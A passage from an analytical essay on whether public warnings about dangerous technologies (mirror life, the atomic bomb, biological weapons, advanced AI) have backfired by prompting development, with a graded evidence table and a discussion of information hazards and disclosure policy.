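The dispute is mostly about where to stop before that point. Adamala would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes a cell's proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror ribosomes are worth developing because they might produce useful medicines more efficiently. He told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and he and others consider it premature to call for a broad moratorium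 on early research. On a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Geneva science foundation, argued for narrow red lines.

Other scientists doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". He also saw little point in raising an alarm so early. By 2026 he ranked the danger at "position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity, though he wanted the discussion to continue. Cara (2026) asked a range of experts for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, and one of them, the materials scientist Richard Robinson, pointed out that nobody knows whether such organisms could survive outside a controlled laboratory.

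Critics point out that sugars called glycans already occur in both left-handed and right-handed forms, even in microbes that cause disease, and that immune systems can recognise both, so some defences may still work against mirror life. Smith replies that partial immunity may not be enough, because children born with a single major immune defect often die young from infections that other children survive. Fady thinks experiments could settle much of this without bringing mirror life any closer, and his centre has drawn up a list of them.

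Esvelt replies that nobody has made a serious attempt to refute the main argument. That is a fair challenge to critics who say only that the technology is distant, since the authors agree that it is. But the lack of such an attempt doesn't show that the worst case is likely, and the authors called their analysis uncertain. The case for stopping relies instead on Smith's argument that scientists can resume the research if the fears prove groundless but cannot unlearn how to make mirror life if the fears prove right.

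### Signs of a backfire

No one is publicly known to have started a project to build a mirror organism after learning of the idea from the article or its press coverage. Such a project would be the clearest sign that the warning had backfired. In July 2026, Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported that no research group was known to be trying to create mirror organisms. The earlier projects have shrunk or ended. Judging by public evidence, fewer people are pursuing mirror life than in 2019.

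The warning deserves some of the credit for this, but it is hard to say how much. Adamala and Glass had changed their minds before it appeared, and the foundations' refusals came afterwards. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, written for Issues in Science and Technology by someone who worked on the technology and then spoke out against it, says that scientists regulated themselves successfully but were lucky to notice the problem in time.

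A government might also start a programme because it feared a rival's. It would probably argue, as Henry Stimson did in 1942, that defence required studying offence. To forestall this argument, the authors recommended that research on countermeasures be open and international, and that nobody make mirror bacteria for it. Smith adds that researchers would not need mirror bacteria, because a mirror-image drug acts on ordinary bacteria just as an ordinary drug would act on mirror bacteria. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, from the think tank RAND, calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" and urges Washington to work with China, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

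A subtler sign that the warning sped up development would be a laboratory hurrying to finish contested work before new rules arrived. Zhu's defence of mirror ribosomes is not such a sign, because he wants them for making medicines, which is unrelated to the warning. The defensive research that the authors hoped for does seem to have begun. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (November 2026), Nield reported a possible way to detect mirror life.

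Far more people now know about mirror life than in 2024. SBS's *'Existential threat'* reports that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life among its reasons for setting the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. Kommersant, a Russian national newspaper, covered the warning in *Опасность зеркальной жизни?* in October 2026. Such coverage can also reach malicious actors. Smith said in 2025 that they concerned him most and that he no longer worried much about well-meaning scientists.

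In the two years since the article appeared, scientists who work openly have mostly stopped pursuing mirror life. That is far too short a time to rule out a secret effort. Western governments took about sixteen years to learn the scale of Biopreparat, and Zawahiri's message about biological weapons came to light only by luck. Even a well-funded programme started the day after publication would, on the usual estimate, need another 8 to 28 years to create mirror life.

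The article will also still be available when mirror life is easier to make. The UN board warned that further progress could lower the cost and allow more people to attempt it. Smith thinks advanced AI could shorten the timetable too, though perhaps by less than for other biological threats, because so much of the work is trial and error in the lab. Publishing was a good bet in 2024, when almost nobody with bad intent could act on the warning, but it will remain one only if scientists and governments keep mirror life that hard to make.

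## What the cases share and where they differ

The warning about mirror life is the clearest case in which people gave up plans to build a technology after hearing that it was dangerous. In most of the other cases somebody did build the technology, but it is often unclear whether the warning made any difference. The table grades the evidence that each case passes each of the four tests. "Strong" means documents from the time or undisputed facts show that the case passes the test. "Moderate" means credible testimony or good circumstantial evidence suggests that it does. "Weak" means the claim depends on hearsay, timing or guesswork. "Contrary" means the best evidence suggests that the case fails the test. A historian could reasonably move several of these grades by a step.

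| Warning and response | Exposure | Motive | Action | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells's novel and Szilard's chain reaction | Strong: his 1934 letter | Weak: he denied it | Strong: patents and experiments | Contrary: others soon had the same idea |
| Einstein's letter and the American uranium committee | Strong | Strong | Strong, but only $6,000 | Weak |
| Fear of a German bomb and the Allied bomb | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate: earlier by an unknown number of years |
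| Laurence's article and the Soviet uranium commission | Strong | Strong | Moderate: a search for uranium | Moderate for the search, weak for the bomb |
| The missile gap and American missiles | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Moderate for the size of the force |
| Steed's article and the French Metro tests | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate for the tests, weak for the programme |
| Steed's article and British and American weapons | Strong | Weak | Weak: weapons came years later | Weak |
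| Banting's alarm and the Canadian programme | Strong | Moderate: mixed with other aims | Strong | Moderate: probably later and smaller |
| The Geneva Protocol and Ishii | Weak | Weak: hearsay | Strong | Weak |
| Western alarm about genetics and Biopreparat | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| American double agents and the Soviet expansion | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| American bioterrorism warnings and al-Qaeda | Strong: Zawahiri's message | Strong | Strong, but small | Moderate: perhaps a year or two |
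| AI risk writers and DeepMind | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Moderate: its first funding |
| AI risk writers and OpenAI | Strong | Strong: Altman's email | Strong | Moderate |
| AI risk writers and Anthropic | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| AI warnings and American talk of a race with China | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| The mirror-life article | Strong | Contrary: researchers gave up the goal | Contrary: no known project | Contrary so far |

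No case gets a strong grade for the counterfactual, which is unsurprising because that test is about events that never happened. The grades for action can also mislead, because the enormous size of Unit 731 and Biopreparat is not evidence that a warning prompted them.

The grades partly reflect which documents survived. Evidence about Japanese and Soviet motives is poor because many records are gone or still secret, while evidence about al-Qaeda is good because a reporter happened to buy a computer the group had used. A weak grade therefore means that nobody has shown the warning mattered, though it may have.

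### Who was listening

The size of a warning's audience is a poor predictor of its effect. Sam Altman wrote his email proposing what became OpenAI for one reader, Elon Musk. William Laurence's article on uranium ran on the front page of the *New York Times*, but it led to a Soviet commission because a historian at Yale mailed it to his father.

Reaching someone powerful is also not enough. Einstein's letter reached the President, who handed the matter to a cautious official, and little came of it. Mark Oliphant got further in 1941 by talking to Ernest Lawrence, a physicist who understood what Oliphant told him and knew whom to tell.

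Attempts to suppress information can similarly end up spreading it, which is known as the Streisand effect. Will Bradshaw's *Exploring the Streisand Effect* (2020) describes a diving company that sued the owners of a popular scuba forum over claims that its equipment was unsafe. The lawsuit never made the national news, but divers heard about it and about the company's recent name change. Divers were the only audience that mattered much to the company, just as the audience that matters for a warning about a weapon is the few people who could build one.

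Those people must also lack something that the warning supplies. Zawahiri gained a reason to pursue biological weapons but not the skill to make them, so the warning helped him little. DeepMind's founders had skill and motive but were short of money, and people worried about AI introduced them to Peter Thiel. Similarly, Lewis and colleagues compare research results to pieces of a puzzle and argue that the most hazardous piece is the one hardest to discover, because it saves an attacker the most work.

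Warning only a small audience is therefore not always safe. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people in AI safety tried to work as quietly as possible because they feared that public or political attention would start a race towards superintelligence. But the few people who heard them included Shane Legg, Musk and Altman, who were unusually well placed to start one. The mirror-life scientists also began with private conversations among the people most able to build the technology, but those people gave it up. Privacy therefore cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

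### What the warning said

Zawahiri, Altman and Scott Bessent each picked out the part of the warning that gave him a reason to act. Zawahiri noticed that biological weapons were said to be easy to make. Altman assumed AI would be powerful and worried about who would have it first. Bessent says nothing else will matter if China pulls ahead.

There is little evidence that warnings work better when they stress that the technology is useless or that everyone would lose by it. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons, he told the world they were not worth having, but Ken Alibek and his Soviet colleagues did not believe him. The mirror-life scientists stressed shared loss and succeeded. Writers who warned that AI might kill everyone, including its builders, also stressed shared loss, but several of their readers founded AI companies.

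The explanation probably lies in the technologies. A mirror bacterium would have few uses even if it were safe, whereas a safe superintelligence might be the most valuable thing anyone has ever made. A warning that everyone would lose is likely to deter people who would gain little by proving it wrong, but those who could gain a great deal have a reason to look for a way around the danger.

### How close the technology was

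No warning can bring a discovery forward by more than the time it would otherwise have taken. For the chain reaction in January 1939, that was a matter of days, so a warning could hardly have sped it up, although many people were able to act on one. By contrast, a rich sponsor might in principle bring mirror life forward by many years, but hardly anyone could do the work.

The largest accelerations seem to have come between these extremes, when scientists knew roughly what to do but nobody with enough money had committed to it. The atomic bomb was at this stage in 1941, when the British report reached Washington. Large language models were at a similar stage in 2019. In both cases the remaining step was a decision to spend money, and fear of what a rival might do tends to prompt such decisions.

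### Builders who point to one another

*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, challenges the usual defence of careful builders, which is that somebody else would have built the technology anyway. It questions who that somebody else was, describing how people working on AI safety did much of the work that advanced AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. For example, several safety researchers joined WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project to let a language model browse the internet, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. According to the essay, ChatGPT was more or less WebGPT without the browsing.

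People still disagree about how much this work mattered. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI from human feedback, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. In response, the essay cites OpenAI's finding that its testers preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

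The essay's author does not remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, but expects they thought someone else would do it if they did not. But their most likely competitors were other researchers who had also entered the field because of safety and were making the same excuse. This matters for the counterfactual test. Suppose one warning led to the founding of three laboratories, any of which could release a certain product this year, while a fourth, which never heard the warning, needs three more years. The product would still arrive this year if any one of the three had never existed, but without the warning none of the three would exist and it would arrive three years later.

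The weak grade for Anthropic in the table therefore understates the effect of the warnings, because it is based on the assumption that OpenAI would already exist. The physicists of 1939 have a better case for saying that the work was already under way, since Fermi and Joliot-Curie reached the chain reaction without anyone warning them about it. Google is an intermediate case. It had invented the transformer for its own reasons and would have built something like ChatGPT eventually, which limits how much longer the technology would have taken without the other companies.

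### False alarms

False alarms met the tests of exposure, motive and action about as easily as true warnings did. Most of them, including those about the German bomb, the missile gap and Anthropic's chatbot, were wrong about a rival but right about the technology.

This kind of mistake is very hard for a government or company to correct, because rivals hide their work and checking takes longer than starting a programme. It can also be hard to notice afterwards, because the programme looks justified once the rival starts its own in response. The main exception is the alarm that reached al-Qaeda. American officials were wrong about the technology, which was much harder to make than they said, and their error attracted a group that could not make it.

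### The warnings that nobody remembers

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. A warning that persuades a general not to ask for money leaves no programme to investigate and probably no memoir. Many other warnings have no effect. The warning about mirror life that *Science* printed in 1992 seems to have had none, and few people would cite it now if the later one had not made news.

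An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that of 100 warnings, 5 backfire, 20 prevent a programme and 75 change nothing. If historians learn of four-fifths of the backfires but only a tenth of the successes, they will know of 4 backfires and 2 successes. Backfires will seem twice as common as successes when they are really a quarter as common.

Some backfires are probably missing too, because a secret programme that began with a warning may stay secret. It is hard to say which group of missing cases is larger.

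Writers on the Streisand effect face the same difficulty. As Bradshaw puts it, "we can see the numerator, but not the denominator". Most coverage repeats the same ten or so examples, while Google receives a vast number of requests to remove links, almost none of which attracts attention. Bradshaw suspects that backfires large enough to reach the general news are very rare, but found few attempts to measure them. One study found that when people republished addresses that Google had removed from its results, traffic to those pages did not jump on average, though in some cases it did. Another found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram, traffic to Instagram fell, but many users learned to get round the censorship and then visited Facebook and Twitter, which China had blocked long before.

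These are studies of censorship, and there is no good reason to expect warnings about weapons to backfire at the same rate. Bostrom says he does not try to determine how common or serious information hazards are. Lewis and colleagues, who blame warnings for the Japanese and al-Qaeda programmes, give no rate either. The famous cases show how a warning can backfire, but a scientist can't use them to estimate the odds for a new one. A useful estimate would start from a list of warnings chosen without knowing what followed, such as every warning about dangerous research that a leading journal printed over thirty years.

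### Advice on when and how to warn

Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to think about hazards before doing the work, while they can still change it. They suggest asking how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available, and whether it will become more dangerous as the necessary techniques get cheaper. They also treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard is usually worse than overestimating it.

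That last rule is sensible for someone deciding whether to publish, but it can do harm when a government applies it to a rival. Leo Szilard reasoned this way about Germany, and the Americans who feared a missile gap reasoned this way about the Soviet Union. Lewis and colleagues do add that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable.

Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who later warned about mirror life, has a stricter rule. His *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) advises against publicising any threat to civilisation that many people could carry out, unless there is a reliable plan to remove it before they can. He takes the rule from computer security, where researchers are expected to keep a flaw private until a fix is ready. He adds that the Secret Service does not publicly discuss the best ways to assassinate the president.

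In Esvelt's scheme, what a discoverer should do depends on the state of the defences. If existing technology can already counter the threat, disclosure is fairly safe. If a countermeasure looks feasible but nobody has made it, the discoverer should keep quiet and help to develop one. If no countermeasure is in sight, Esvelt thinks the discoverer can only stay silent and look for a safer way to achieve the original research's goal, so that other scientists have less reason to pursue the same research.

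He followed this rule himself in 2013, when he conceived a type of gene drive, a technique for spreading an engineered trait through a wild species. He told nobody until he was confident that defenders would have the advantage. A gene drive takes many generations to spread and leaves an obvious genetic trace, and another gene drive can overwrite it. Esvelt (2018) says in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that he and his colleagues also consulted experts from several fields before describing the method in print.

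Esvelt's later paper is somewhat at odds with his own advice. It warns the public that within a decade tens of thousands of people may be able to cause pandemics, so it stresses both how destructive such attacks could be and how easy, the themes that had interested Zawahiri. Esvelt could answer that the paper proposes defences, and that by his account nobody yet knew of a virus that would make such an attack possible. The mirror life warning also fits his rule only loosely. He and others discussed the subject privately for almost three years, but when the scientists published they had no countermeasure, and their plan was for nobody to build it.

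Esvelt also points out that a rogue state would struggle to convince anyone that it had a new pandemic weapon, because the supporting data are easy to fake. People are much more likely to believe a respectable laboratory. This is a problem for anyone giving a warning, because a reputation that gets a government's attention will also get an attacker's.

Bradshaw's advice concerns attempts to hide information, which attract attention because conflict is interesting, the effort suggests that the information is valuable, and many people resent censorship. Organisations that are secretive about everything, such as Apple or the National Security Agency, reveal less each time they refuse to talk. American physicists did the opposite in 1940 when they abruptly stopped publishing on one active subject, and Georgy Flyorov noticed its absence from their journals.

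### What silence costs

In an essay about biological risk, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that people who worry about information hazards often shut down conversations even when the information is already public. They argue that this discourages talented people from joining the field and leaves politicians with little reason to fund defences. It also lets dangerous work continue, because people who might object never hear about it. In the early 1970s, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory mentioned a planned experiment to other students, and another scientist objected. According to Crawford and colleagues, the laboratory had not fully thought through the dangers until then. Berg went on to lead the call for a pause in such work.

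Public accusations can also expose an attack. Crawford and colleagues report that investigators found the source of the Rajneesh cult's food poisonings only after one of the cult's leaders publicly asked for an inquiry into its laboratory.

Gregory Lewis, who led the paper on biotechnology, partly disagreed in a reply to the essay. He wrote that people who work on biological security often have other reasons for discretion. The field is old, politically sensitive and full of experienced specialists, and a newcomer can discredit a good idea by presenting it badly. He thought the usual way to get something done was to win over the relevant experts and build a coalition. The mirror-life scientists did much the same, and might have achieved less if they had begun with a newspaper article.

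Secrecy can also prolong a false alarm. In 2013 scientists who believed they had found a new type of bacterial toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no antitoxin would work against it. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited the number of laboratories that could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins were useless. Withholding the sequence had delayed the discovery that the threat was much smaller than feared.

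Silence also denies people a say. Esvelt argued in 2018 that scientists should not develop gene drives in secret, because gene drives would alter shared ecosystems and people deserve a timely voice in decisions intended to affect them. AI raises the same issue on a larger scale. Altman's 2015 plan for OpenAI would have left the hardest decisions to five people.

Consent and secrecy are hard to reconcile. For research too hazardous to discuss openly, Esvelt proposes confidential review by experts with no stake in the project. This may protect the public, but without the public's agreement. Crawford and colleagues note that telling one key researcher sometimes brings nearly all the benefit of publication with little of the risk. This works when the danger has a technical remedy, but is much less useful when the remedy is a law or treaty, because legislators can hardly pass one without explaining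 why.

### Whether anyone can reliably improve the distant future

Some writers draw a much larger conclusion from stories like these, that anyone trying to improve the distant future is "clueless". They argue that nobody can foresee the effects that matter most, and that these could easily outweigh the intended ones. Anthony DiGiovanni makes a strong version of this argument, which *The Train to Arbitraryland* calls the unawareness argument. He addresses it to people who want to do good impartially, counting everyone their actions will ever affect. He argues that these people have trouble estimating the chances of outcomes they have thought of, and that there are also outcomes they have never thought of, so any precise estimate of the total effect would be arbitrary.

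Suppose a scientist can say only that a warning would do something between lowering the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points and raising it by one (the numbers are invented). Many people would take the middle of the range, a fall of half a point, and give the warning. In DiGiovanni's view, nothing justifies choosing the middle over any other value in the range, so the warning's effect on the chance of catastrophe gives the scientist no reason to prefer speaking to keeping quiet.

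The AI cases are the most obvious evidence for this view. In the 2000s, many of the people warning about the dangers of superintelligence thought this was clearly helpful, but their warnings contributed to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. If thoughtful people were wrong even about whether they were helping or doing harm, their successors may be wrong too.

One weakness of this evidence is that such reversals are not very common even in a collection of famous backfires. For about half the cases in the table, the evidence that the warning sped anything up is weak at best, and a warning that made no difference does not show that good intentions tend to produce bad results. A sample that wasn't chosen for famous backfires would presumably contain even fewer reversals.

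People also foresaw some of the trouble. In 2011, Legg said that raising awareness of AI risk could backfire, and Bostrom described attention hazards. They and others may have misjudged this risk, but they were aware of it. A defender of the argument can rightly reply that they knew of it only in general terms. Nobody predicted that a conference would lead DeepMind to an investor, or that DeepMind's sale to Google would help provoke the founding of OpenAI. But knowing about a risk in general terms is often enough to act on. The scientists who warned about mirror life did not need to know who might misuse their article before deciding to brief governments first.

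The argument is stronger when applied to outcomes, because even where a warning plainly sped up a technology, it is hard to say whether this was bad in the long run. Haydn Belfield thinks that countries might have controlled the atomic bomb more easily if it had arrived in the 1950s. Someone else could argue that the world was lucky to see what the bomb did while only one country had it. Christiano thinks that the early growth of language models did more good than harm. Even *What just happened?*, which is scathing about safety researchers' part in speeding up AI, does not say with confidence that the acceleration was bad for the world. It concludes more narrowly that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power".

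These cases are too recent to show effects on the distant future. The oldest is little more than a century old, and nobody has seen the final result of any of them. They fit equally well with the view that long-run effects are impossible to predict and the view that preventing a disaster usually makes the future better. Cases from a thousand years ago would not help much, because the effects of a medieval decision on the present are even harder to trace.

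*The Train to Arbitraryland* suggests a more promising test. It starts with an idealised choice about a button and a certain catastrophe, then gradually adds uncertainty and risks of backfire to find the point at which a justified preference becomes arbitrary. The unawareness argument requires that this point always comes before any choice people face in real life, and the paper identifies this premise as a possible weak spot in the argument.

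The warnings in these cases would fall at different points on that line. Telling a biologist in private that a planned organism might be lethal, when the biologist has little to gain from making it, is fairly close to the button. Starting an AI company to stop a worse one from winning is much further away, because it depends on guesses about rivals, investors and governments over many years. On the available evidence, the effects of starting the company look harder to predict. The record therefore supports taking care over how one warns much more than it supports the claim that all such efforts are a gamble.

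Even if the unawareness argument were correct, it would not favour silence, because keeping quiet has unforeseeable effects too. A scientist who accepted the argument would have to decide on other grounds, such as the likely effect on people alive today, and she would still need to know who would hear a warning.
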